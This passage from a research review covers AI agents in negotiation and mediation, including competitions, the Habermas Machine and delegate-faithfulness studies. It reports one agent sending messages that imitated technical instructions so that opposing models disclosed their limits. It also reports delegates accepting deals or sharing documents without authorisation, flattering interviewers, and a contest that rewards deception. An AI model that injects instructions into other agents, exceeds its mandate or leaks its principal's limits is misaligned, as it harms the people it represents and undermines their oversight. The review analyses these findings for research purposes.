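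In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from online games between people for eight tactics, including discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The link was strongest for discussing moves, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

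Some of this link may arise because players who are doing well have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them. Talkative players also use more of every tactic. Li and colleagues tried to control for message length and the strength of a player's position, but could not assign tactics to players at random. They also found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that training on human games brings the mix closer to that of people. This would not necessarily make a model win more often.

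### The MIT competition

Diplomacy can have only one outright winner, so it is a poor test of whether agents can find deals that benefit everyone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition, run from MIT, that used more ordinary tasks. Its 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and included students, academics and practitioners. They wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained alone. To make the agents rely on those instructions, the researchers began every prompt by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation.

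In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each task, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role. There were 64,262 negotiations over the table and 38,612 in each of the final's three tasks, for a total of 180,098.

The furniture sales involved only a price, so whatever one side gained the other lost. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions across them. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth*, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and separately for *dominance*, meaning firmness in pressing one's own, so an agent could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings agreed well with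 GPT-4.5's.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Apparently less often |
| Own gain on price, counting failed talks | Higher | Higher |
| Own points in contracts, counting failed talks | Higher | No significant effect |
| Joint gains in contracts, counting failed talks | Higher | No significant effect |
| Own points in contracts, deals only | Lower | Higher |
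| Joint gains in contracts, deals only | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents ended more talks without agreement, but also that dominance significantly affected only how much value an agent claimed, so the link between dominance and failed talks is uncertain.

The pattern for warmth is clearer. Warmth helped agents because it made the other side less likely to walk away. It did not get them better terms, and once a deal was certain, there was no sign that it produced better trades across issues. As a hypothetical example, suppose a warm agent closes 80 of its 100 negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold agent closes 60 of 100 and earns 60 points per deal. The warm agent finishes ahead by 4,000 points to 3,600, even though each of its deals is worth less.

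Agents reached agreement in 63 per cent of the rental negotiations on average, but the most successful agent did so in 87 per cent against the same field. Many pairs therefore evidently missed deals that both sides could have accepted. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal.

The entrants seem to have expected the opposite. Among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, agents became colder and more dominant on average after their designers saw how they had compared with the others. A government preparing an AI delegate to face a rival would be under even stronger pressure to make it tough.

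Entrants chose their own instructions, so the competition cannot fully separate the effect of warmth from that of other things good designers do. A careful person may write instructions that are both friendlier and clearer. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* of a limit that matters for diplomacy: warmth may count for less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. The agents also rated their satisfaction with their opponents, and warm agents were rated well. In a separate check on 228 cases, such AI ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's ratings, so they are a fair but rough guide to how a person would feel.

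MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names NegoMate as the overall winner. NegoMate relied on preparation. Before each negotiation, it worked through its role and aims, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. An agent built on this principle earned the most points in the contract negotiations, came in the top 1 per cent for joint gains and still left its opponents more satisfied than almost any other agent did. It also hid its preparation from them. Human negotiators know that they should prepare like this, but few have time to do it thoroughly before every meeting. The result is encouraging for AI advisers as well as delegates, since an adviser can do the same preparation for a person who then does the talking.

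### Agents that give away their limits

One of the agents that claimed the most value instead sent messages that imitated technical instructions, which led opposing models to disclose the offers they were prepared to make. It then held out for the best one. It didn't win the overall prize because the rankings also counted the other side's satisfaction, on which it placed in the bottom 12 per cent.

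In negotiations between states, satisfaction would offer little protection. A rival that learned a delegate's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept, could offer exactly that and keep the entire bargaining range. Human negotiators sometimes reveal information by accident, but few would disclose their government's limits when asked.

A ministry could reduce the danger by keeping the reservation value out of the language model. The delegate would negotiate towards a target, while a separate, conventional program would hold this limit and check any text before the delegate could accept it. An opponent could still probe for the limit with repeated offers, but it could not learn the limit by asking the delegate.

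Some contests for negotiating software explicitly reward deception. In a task for ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, designers build an agent that is scored on both the agreement it reaches and how well it misleads its opponent. Such an agent might serve its owner well in a simple sale. But if both sides brought one to a mediator, the agents' false priorities could keep the mediator from finding a good trade, as in the inspections example.

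### Promises without force

Fearon proved that, with a narrow exception, rational rivals can't change the risk of war through declarations that have no direct effect on either side's payoffs. Language models respond to such declarations anyway. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play simple two-player games for ten rounds, each against a copy of itself. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the players sent each other one sentence before every round, but did not have to tell the truth or do what they said.

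Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. The researchers compared 96 combinations of model, game and background story, and one of the stories was about international relations. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in five. Players with messages also settled on mutual cooperation more often, which raised their average earnings by 0.4 to 1 point a round, depending on the game.

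Much of this improvement came from two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, which behaved very oddly without messages. They switched actions more than nine times in ten, even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. Gemma and Falcon switched less to begin with, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. The average is therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would treat an assurance from a rival.

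It does suggest a test that a government should run before it uses a delegate. An agent that cooperates more after a friendly message is pleasant to deal with when the message is sincere, but a dishonest rival can send the same message and then cheat. The government could pair its delegate with an agent that always promises cooperation and regularly breaks its word, and count how many rounds pass before the promises stop making the delegate more cooperative.

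### Trade deals, simulated and real

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates what happens to an economy after the parties reach a deal, whereas most negotiating games end at the agreement. Six countries, each with needs that the others cannot see, negotiate once a year for five years over tariffs and shares of trade. A program checks whether the signed terms are feasible, applies them and calculates how much each country actually delivers. If an exporter can produce 100 units and has promised 80 to each of two equally important customers, each gets 50. A deal can also hurt countries outside it, because an importer that guarantees one supplier 30 per cent of its market leaves only 70 per cent for the others to share.

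Kong and colleagues designed an agent that learns from the results of earlier deals. It scored 68.8 on an index of economic health that includes growth, inflation and unemployment. A language model that only reasoned step by step scored 57.1, although it reached agreement 75 per cent of the time. Over 20 successive runs, the agent's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no lessons from earlier runs reached 65.2.

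Kong and colleagues chose the index's weights themselves and do not claim that it predicts real economies. They were also testing their own agent. But their warning about counting agreements does not depend on the index, because a negotiator can increase its number of agreements by promising the same goods twice.

*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) used real disputes instead. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can raise concerns about another member's trade measures in WTO committees, often at one meeting after another. Banerjee and Dasgupta collected 1,170 concerns from 1995 to 2026 and gave six models three tasks: identify the products in dispute, identify the responding country with its name removed, and write that country's final statement.

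The models identified the country correctly in 81 to 93 per cent of cases, and hiding the names of all the other countries as well made almost no difference. All six models were substantially more accurate for Western members than for other members. The WTO publishes the minutes, which could be in the training data, so the models may have recognised some disputes rather than worked out the answer. For products, the models tended to add categories that were not part of the dispute.

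Writing the final statement is the task closest to what a government would want from a model playing its rival in a rehearsal. The generated statements were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with what the countries actually said. In one dispute, China complained about Türkiye's extra tariffs on electric vehicles. Türkiye at first only thanked China for its interest and said that officials were discussing the matter. Six months later, it argued that its electric vehicle sector was an infant industry of strategic importance and that the tariff was within its agreed limits. A delegation that had rehearsed against polite generalities would have been prepared only for the first answer.

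### What the rules leave out

A game's designers decide in advance what the players can negotiate about. The agents in the MIT competition could find a better combination of contract terms, but they were scored on a fixed list of issues. An agent trained on such games would get no practice at changing the list the way the test ban negotiators did, and might learn to avoid changing it.

The designers also give each agent its goals. In TradeWar, each agent knows its own country's needs but not those of its rivals. Real governments are often unsure how much they would give up for an inspection, and their ministries disagree about it. An agent that performs very well with clear priorities may perform badly with vague ones, or fill the gaps with guesses that no minister has approved.

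None of these games includes what Putnam called the second table, where people at home can reject the deal. If each of two legislatures independently approved 80 per cent of the deals its negotiators signed, 36 per cent of the deals would fail. The risk may be greater for the warm agents in the MIT competition, because their contracts earned them fewer points and so might look only slightly better than no deal to a sceptical legislature. The agents that reach the most agreements might not be the ones whose agreements are most likely to be ratified. Researchers could test this cheaply by having other models play the legislature, with priorities slightly different from the negotiator's, and vote on the finished text.

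The other large omission is how negotiations play out over time. The agents exchanged about seven messages on average when negotiating over the table and about twenty over the rental contract, and neither could remember any earlier meeting. The WTO concerns lasted two and a half years on average, and the longest lasted twenty. TradeWar does follow a deal after it is signed, but the program applies valid terms automatically, so the countries never have to decide whether to honour them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that repeated dealings could change their results and might make warmth matter more. The agent that tricked its opponents into revealing their limits would probably also do worse under repeated dealings, since it would have to face them again after they had found out.

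## Experiments with AI mediators

AI agents in simulated negotiations usually accept profitable offers because their designers told them to seek profit, but people sometimes refuse such offers because they are angry or distrust whoever proposed them. Several research groups have therefore tested AI mediators on people, usually by comparing them with human mediators or with no mediator. The best-known study was about political opinions, so its participants were not bargaining over how to divide anything.

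### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with opposing political views can endorse together. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how free discussion among equals could lead to agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, on questions including whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

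The system is a *caucus mediator*, which hears each person in private before it proposes anything. The members of a group, usually five people, never speak to each other. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
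4. The system treats the predictions as ballots, counts them and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the system counts the real ballots by the same rule.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

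Nearly identical drafts can split the vote if the system counts only first choices. Suppose three of the five members favour a compromise that the model has worded in three ways. Each wording might get one vote, and a statement that only the other two members liked would then win with two votes. Tessler and colleagues chose a counting rule that prevents this.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, trained further on data from earlier discussions. They outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given a prompt but no further training. Today's models might outperform them with only a prompt, but the result suggests that the votes of past groups were valuable training data. Nobody has a comparable record for rival states. Treaty talks produce a final text, and perhaps some drafts, but no record of how each government honestly ranked them.

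### How much agreement it produced

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, which worked in their favour, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

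Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Rivals would probably care more about those two qualities than about clear prose.

Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have valued it more because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but one version of the system ignored them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, which suggests that the critiques improved the text.

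The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds. Their index of group agreement is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The index rose by about eight points on average. When one member of a group of five changes sides, the index moves by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions.

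In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not increase, so reading opposing views was apparently not enough. But members' views also moved closer together when their group preferred the human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from hearing people privately and then proposing a common text, whether a person or an AI writes it.

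Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. According to an analysis of the wording, their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Members' opinions still tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for three weekly online sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. This is the least encouraging result for using the system between rivals, because Brexit was the question that most clearly divided people into opposing camps.

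The Habermas Machine's voting rule would also need to change for treaty talks. If four of five countries rank a draft first, it wins, even if the fifth would rather have no treaty. A mediator between rivals would have to discard every draft that any party considers worse than no treaty before counting votes. The Habermas Machine always produces a winner, but this change would sometimes leave no drafts to vote on.

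### Whether agreement is the right aim

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) raises a similar objection from democratic theory. He argues that the design assumes every discussion should end in agreement and doesn't allow for the conclusion that people's positions are irreconcilable. In his view, this misreads Habermas, who considered openness to agreement a condition of honest debate but called consensus itself "unattainable". He also objects that participants never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. An AI system wrote the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, though he accepts that people could use the machine on their own questions.

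Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens". They want parties, trade unions and social movements included, because political conflicts play out through such organisations. Leaving them out is even more serious in talks between rivals than in a citizens' assembly. In Putnam's model of ratification, those who can block a deal at home are often organised groups, and a statement that pleases five individuals does nothing to win them over. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics as sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

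Palomo Hernández accuses the designers of maximising the group's average satisfaction. This criticism better fits an earlier version of the system, since that was one of the methods they tried in 2022. The 2024 version uses rankings, so a member gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Rankings can also identify a trade across issues if the parties rank whole packages. In the inspections example, both states would rank the trade, worth 70 points to each, above the even split, worth 50. They could still lie about their rankings, as they could to any mediator.

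The designers discuss many of these problems in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it for a symposium in April 2025, before Palomo Hernández's article appeared. They suggest that a group statement could record what people agree on and where they still disagree, giving them an agenda for further talks. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people remain free to reject. They also concede that keeping participants apart may prevent them from building trust and empathy, both of which may be needed to resolve a conflict.

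The essay goes further than the critics on manipulation, which matters a great deal between rivals. The system relies on people giving their opinions sincerely, and participants who used it repeatedly might learn how to manipulate it. The essay calls for tests in which people deliberately try to do so. It mentions negotiations between states as a speculative use, perhaps only for the first phase, with existing methods used for the higher-stakes details.

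The critics are right that the 2024 experiments rewarded agreement and did not test how well the machine could describe a disagreement. A vague text can win wide support without settling anything, and large groups might get short, bland statements, a risk acknowledged in the essay. But the objection to private hearings is weaker in diplomacy than in a citizens' assembly, because human mediators often keep hostile delegations apart when meeting face to face would make things worse.

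### A dispute with something to trade

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a dispute that was closer to a negotiation. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and apologies.

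The 164 sellers were people recruited online in the United States. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always played the buyer, partly because people in that role often don't show the anger that leads to deadlock. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an AI mediator, and some had a human mediator, one of 50 other recruits. In the AI version, a small model rated after every message how badly the dispute needed help, and a larger model wrote to the parties if the rating was high enough. The human mediators read nearly the same instructions as the AI.

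Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. Hale and Gratch used these weights to measure the room for trades:

*Room for trades = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' weights*

Cosine similarity multiplies the two sides' weights for each issue, adds up the results, and divides the total by the "length" of each side's list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the inspections example, A's weights are 70 and 30 and B's are 30 and 70. The products add up to 70 × 30 + 30 × 70 = 4,200, and each list has a length of √5,800, so the similarity is 4,200/5,800, or about 0.72. The room for trades is 1 minus the similarity, or about 0.28. It would be 0 for two sides with identical weights and 1 for two sides that each cared only about a different issue.

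The measure ignores reservation values. A and B would still score 0.28 if both refused anything below 75 points, even though no package could then satisfy them both. The experiment also seems to have given many sellers little to trade. The simulated buyer put 57 of its points on the refund, and sellers put an average of 39 on avoiding one. A seller with the average weights on all four issues would have scored only about 0.08 with this buyer, though individual sellers varied a lot.

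| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Sellers' negative emotion after an intervention | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade | 38% | 7% | None |

The clearest effect was a drop in negative emotion. The score for negative emotion combines GPT-4.1's ratings of anger, fear and sadness in each message, on a scale from 0 to 1. Angry people often cool down without help, so Hale and Gratch also had the small model mark where it would have stepped in during disputes without a mediator. They found no significant drop in negative emotion at those points. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed moderately well with those of human raters for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, so the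 result is best read as evidence about anger.

The differences in how often talks failed could easily be due to chance. With so few disputes, the figures are compatible with an AI mediator causing anywhere from about 8 percentage points more failures than a human one to 30 points fewer. Sellers who became calmer did not necessarily become more willing to settle. The same could be true of government leaders, who may express anger to satisfy people at home and soften their tone without changing their demands.

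The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators in joint gains grew with the room for trades, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyer's.

Hale and Gratch also counted every failed negotiation as zero points, so the measure mixes the number of deals with their quality. As with the warm agents in the MIT competition, a higher average may only mean that more talks ended in a deal. The analysis compares the AI only with the human mediators, so it does not show that parties gained more with an AI mediator than they would have with no mediator.

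Differences between the mediators' messages could plausibly explain any advantage the AI had. One AI message let the parties choose between an apology with store credit and a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey. Both packages also dealt with the reviews. A human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise, which was true but of little help. Trained mediators would presumably have done better than these novices, and so might novices who were reminded to propose trades.

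The AI mediator also had information that it would rarely have between rivals, because Hale and Gratch showed every mediator both sides' weights. The human mediators had the same information but made less use of it. Sellers had no obvious reason to misstate their priorities, since the researchers used those priorities to calculate the sellers' bonuses. But their priorities were not very stable. When sellers restated them after the dispute, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58. A mediator working from the first list may therefore have pursued trades that some sellers no longer wanted. The same problem could arise with a government whose ministries disagree.

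The results are harder to apply to two human opponents because the buyer was simulated, as Hale and Gratch acknowledge. A language model may accept suggestions from another language model more readily than an angry person would.

### Interviews before the talks

Mediators who don't receive a list of the parties' priorities have to ask about them, and many don't ask enough before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. The paper's AI interviewer is meant to provide these conversations by asking each party about preferences and limits.

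In the first of two studies, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI interviewer for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

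However, the AI flattered students, affirming what they had said in about 37 per cent of its messages, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. A trade requires each party to give way on something, so a party that leaves its interview caring more about every issue is harder to help. If the same system interviewed two rivals separately and affirmed what each said, both might arrive at the talks more determined.

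The researchers rewrote the instructions so that the interviewer would challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the roommates disagreed. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation fell to 17 per cent of messages. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The study was too small to establish that bluntness reduces trust. The researchers also reported no new figures on how important the issues seemed to students afterwards, so the study does not show that the change prevented students from hardening their positions.

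These are weak grounds for comparing AI with expert mediators. The paper calls its human mediators professional but doesn't describe their training, and it doesn't say whether the researchers assigned students at random. No negotiation followed the interviews, so the study doesn't show whether better preparation would have led to better deals. Affirmation and entrenchment may also have had a common cause, such as a difference between the two groups of students.

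An interviewer that infers preferences well would also create a problem for rivals, because a delegation might reveal more in ten minutes than its government had authorised. After each conversation, the system writes a report for the human mediator on the party's interests and emotions and on what the talks should focus on, so everything the delegation revealed would be in one place. The delegation would at least want to read the report before the mediator does, to correct mistakes and find out what it had given away.

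### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment risked a bonus of up to three dollars, and the students never had to live with their roommates. Parties to a war answer to people at home, remember earlier betrayals and may have reason to keep up a deception for years. Researchers could reproduce some of these conditions by putting people on both sides, hiding the parties' priorities from the mediator, paying parties who mislead it and making each deal subject to a vote by teammates. Professional mediators could then handle half the disputes with AI help and half without.

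*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of deliberation among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society, held between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The Israelis were Jewish, and the Palestinians included citizens of Israel and people from Gaza and the West Bank. The process combined language models with group dialogues and *bridging-based ranking*, which favours statements with support on both sides of a divide.

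This kind of ranking can give a very different result from a simple count. Suppose one side has 70 people and the other has 30. Everyone on the larger side supports one statement and everyone on the smaller side rejects it, while 60 per cent of each side supports a second statement. A simple count puts the first statement ahead, by 70 per cent to 60. If each statement's score is its support on the less favourable side, the first gets 0 and the second gets 60. For rivals, this rule is better than a majority vote because the larger side cannot win by numbers alone.

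The participants finished with a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of each side supported. That is impressive agreement between people whose communities were at war, and it shows that the method can work in such conditions. But Konya and colleagues describe a case study with no comparison group, so the result does not show how much the AI contributed. The participants were also peacebuilders, who are unusually willing to look for common ground, and the partner organisation, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, exists to bring such people together.

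A joint demand to world leaders is also easier to sign than a concession to the other side. The participants could not commit a government or an armed group to anything, but they could give official negotiators evidence that some proposals had support in both societies. A survey of the wider public would be needed to show how far that support extended beyond people who already worked for peace.

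## Experiments with AI advisers and delegates

Both sides have to accept a mediator, but a government can start using an AI adviser or delegate without asking its rival. Consumers can already use such agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that negotiate household bills and phone small businesses to ask about prices. Most experiments also involve modest stakes, but they can still measure how much an agent adds to what people achieve alone and whether it does what its principal wants.

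### Advice, feedback and delegation compared

Zhu and colleagues' chip game is the fullest comparison of these roles. They recruited 324 people online and analysed the 81 three-person groups (243 people) in which everyone finished the session. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap of coloured chips, such as seven red ones for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade. Players could not bargain freely in words. Their bonuses averaged $4.50 and depended on how much they increased the value of their chips.

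The best trades often exchange unequal numbers of chips. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to the proposer and 40 cents to another player, and a green chip is worth 80 cents to the proposer and 60 cents to the other player. If the proposer offered three reds for three greens, the trade would cost the other player 60 cents, so the offer would fail. Offering seven reds for three greens would earn each of them a dollar. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups captured only 54 per cent of the possible gains, partly because people favoured cautious trades and one-for-one swaps.

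Each group played three games in random order, one with the Advisor, one with the Coach and one with the Delegate, whose moves the player could not veto. The same language model powered all three, and players decided on every turn whether to use that game's assistant.

| Form of help | Share of possible gains the groups captured | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 62.1% | 47 |
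| Coach | 56.3% | 37 |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 107 |
| No AI (earlier experiment) | 53.7% | 52 |

People clearly preferred the Advisor, usually because it was effective or left them in control. Groups earned most with the Delegate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference in earnings between games with the Delegate and games without AI would be significant on its own, but not after correcting for the three forms of help tested (p = 0.10). The games without AI also had different players, although Zhu and colleagues matched the recruitment, pay and interface.

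The Advisor used the same model but made almost no difference, which is also puzzling. Zhu and colleagues think players edited or ignored its best offers, which tended to be large and complicated. But players consulted the Advisor on about 55 per cent of their offers and sent 71 per cent of its suggestions unchanged. The AI alone therefore wrote about 39 per cent of all offers in the Advisor games, compared with 49 per cent in the Delegate games. That ten-point difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in results between the Advisor and the Delegate, so some of the gap may be chance.

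The other players may have gained too. In the Delegate games, players who wrote all their own offers captured 21.8 per cent of their group's possible gains on average, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who used the Delegate and 17.9 per cent for players in the games without AI. Zhu and colleagues conclude that delegates improve the market for everybody by proposing better trades. The accepted offers support this conclusion, since the Delegate's gave the recipient significantly more than the ones people wrote themselves.

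However, the gain for non-users was not significant after correction either (p = 0.16). Players also chose whether to use the Delegate, so the non-users may have been better at the game already. People who wanted no AI found the games less taxing, and those who did tended to earn more. If delegates improved the market, players should also have earned more when the other two used AI more often, but Zhu and colleagues found no significant link.

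Governments would probably refuse to use a delegate they could not overrule. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the player a short time to veto the agent's move, but they did not test this. If their explanation of the Advisor's poor results is right, a veto could remove much of the benefit, since officials would block the unfamiliar offers that make delegation worthwhile. Rival states might also block these offers because they worry about what the other side will do with its gains, whereas a chip player loses nothing when someone else does well.

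### Briefing an agent and leaving it to bargain

People can also give an agent its instructions in advance and stay out of the negotiation. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Their agents then bargained with each other without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

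Some employees asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one, but Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sales or prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the difference. They were apparently more ambitious about price, or perhaps had better things to sell.

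Instructions seemed to matter more in the MIT competition, where warmer agents closed more deals, than in Anthropic's study. The MIT entrants wrote instructions designed to win and could revise them between rounds, while Anthropic's staff made a few remarks in a chat. With only 69 participants, Anthropic's study could also have missed a moderate effect. The safest conclusion is that careful instructions can change an agent's results, but a casual request to be tough may achieve very little.

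Agents that negotiate with people may need different instructions again. At a summit held by Harvard's Program on Negotiation (2025), Michelle Vaccaro presented preliminary results from an experiment in which people negotiated with chatbots or with other people. Chatbots with no special instructions left their counterparts more satisfied than human negotiators did, but got worse terms. Telling the chatbots to be both warm and dominant improved their counterparts' satisfaction and the terms they got.

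### What a delegate has to get right

A delegate first has to learn what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their tastes. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that missing information about people limited the market more than poor trading did. In the earlier market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

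A foreign ministry would spend more than five minutes briefing a delegate, but its priorities would be harder to state. In Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, people's rankings of four simple issues had changed noticeably by the end of the talks. Different ministries might give a delegate contradictory rankings from the start.

An AI delegate can make up for a poor briefing by going back to its user with questions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another language model. Across 11,200 runs with eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was about half as large when the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start but was passive afterwards. There was no gain when the user only gave replies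 such as "I'll leave it to you".

The gains came mostly from harder bargaining. They were largest in games about a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where players divided several goods that they valued differently, consulting the user made no significant difference. A government should therefore not assume that keeping in touch with its delegate will help the delegate find trades across issues.

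Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to an agent's repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's coding product can therefore ask users to approve a whole plan in advance and lets them intervene later. Approving a plan in advance is harder in a negotiation, because the plan depends on what the other side does.

A government could instead give its delegate two thresholds. In the inspections example, state A might let its delegate accept any package worth at least 60 points, require it to ask before accepting one worth between 40 and 60, and forbid it to accept anything lower. A delegate that accepted 55 without asking would exceed its authority, even if the government would have approved. If the government raised its minimum to 50 during the talks, a delegate that signed for 45 would be following an outdated mandate.

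*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models on mandates of this kind in 1,435 simulated disputes over matters such as refunds, deposits and bicycle sales. In 2 to 23 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, the agent accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval. When the simulated principal tightened its limit partway through, 13 per cent of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. When disclosed secrets and deals below the minimum are also counted, 48 per cent of all agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, though a ministry that judged its delegate by the number of agreements reached would have counted them all as successes.

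Anyone can download and run all the models tested, which have at most about 120 billion parameters, so leading commercial systems might do better. Liu also programmed the other side to exploit every disclosed limit, which he says current language models often fail to do. His estimate of the harm from disclosure is therefore pessimistic for consumers, but it is reasonable to assume that a hostile intelligence service would exploit every limit it learned.

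Ordinary software can enforce part of a mandate. Liu tested this on one model, where a separate program that checked binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. The program did not prevent disclosure, because it did not read the agent's messages, and the overall rate of faithful success did not improve significantly. Keeping the reservation value out of the language model, as suggested earlier, would prevent some disclosures, but the model would still know other sensitive information, such as a deadline.

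### Loyalty and flattery

Language models often defer to whoever they are talking to, which for a delegate is usually the rival. In an example from Li and Shi, an agent selling a car reveals the seller's minimum when asked, then accepts an offer below it because the buyer threatens to leave. They argue that this behavior has the same cause as ordinary flattery of users, but do not test this directly.

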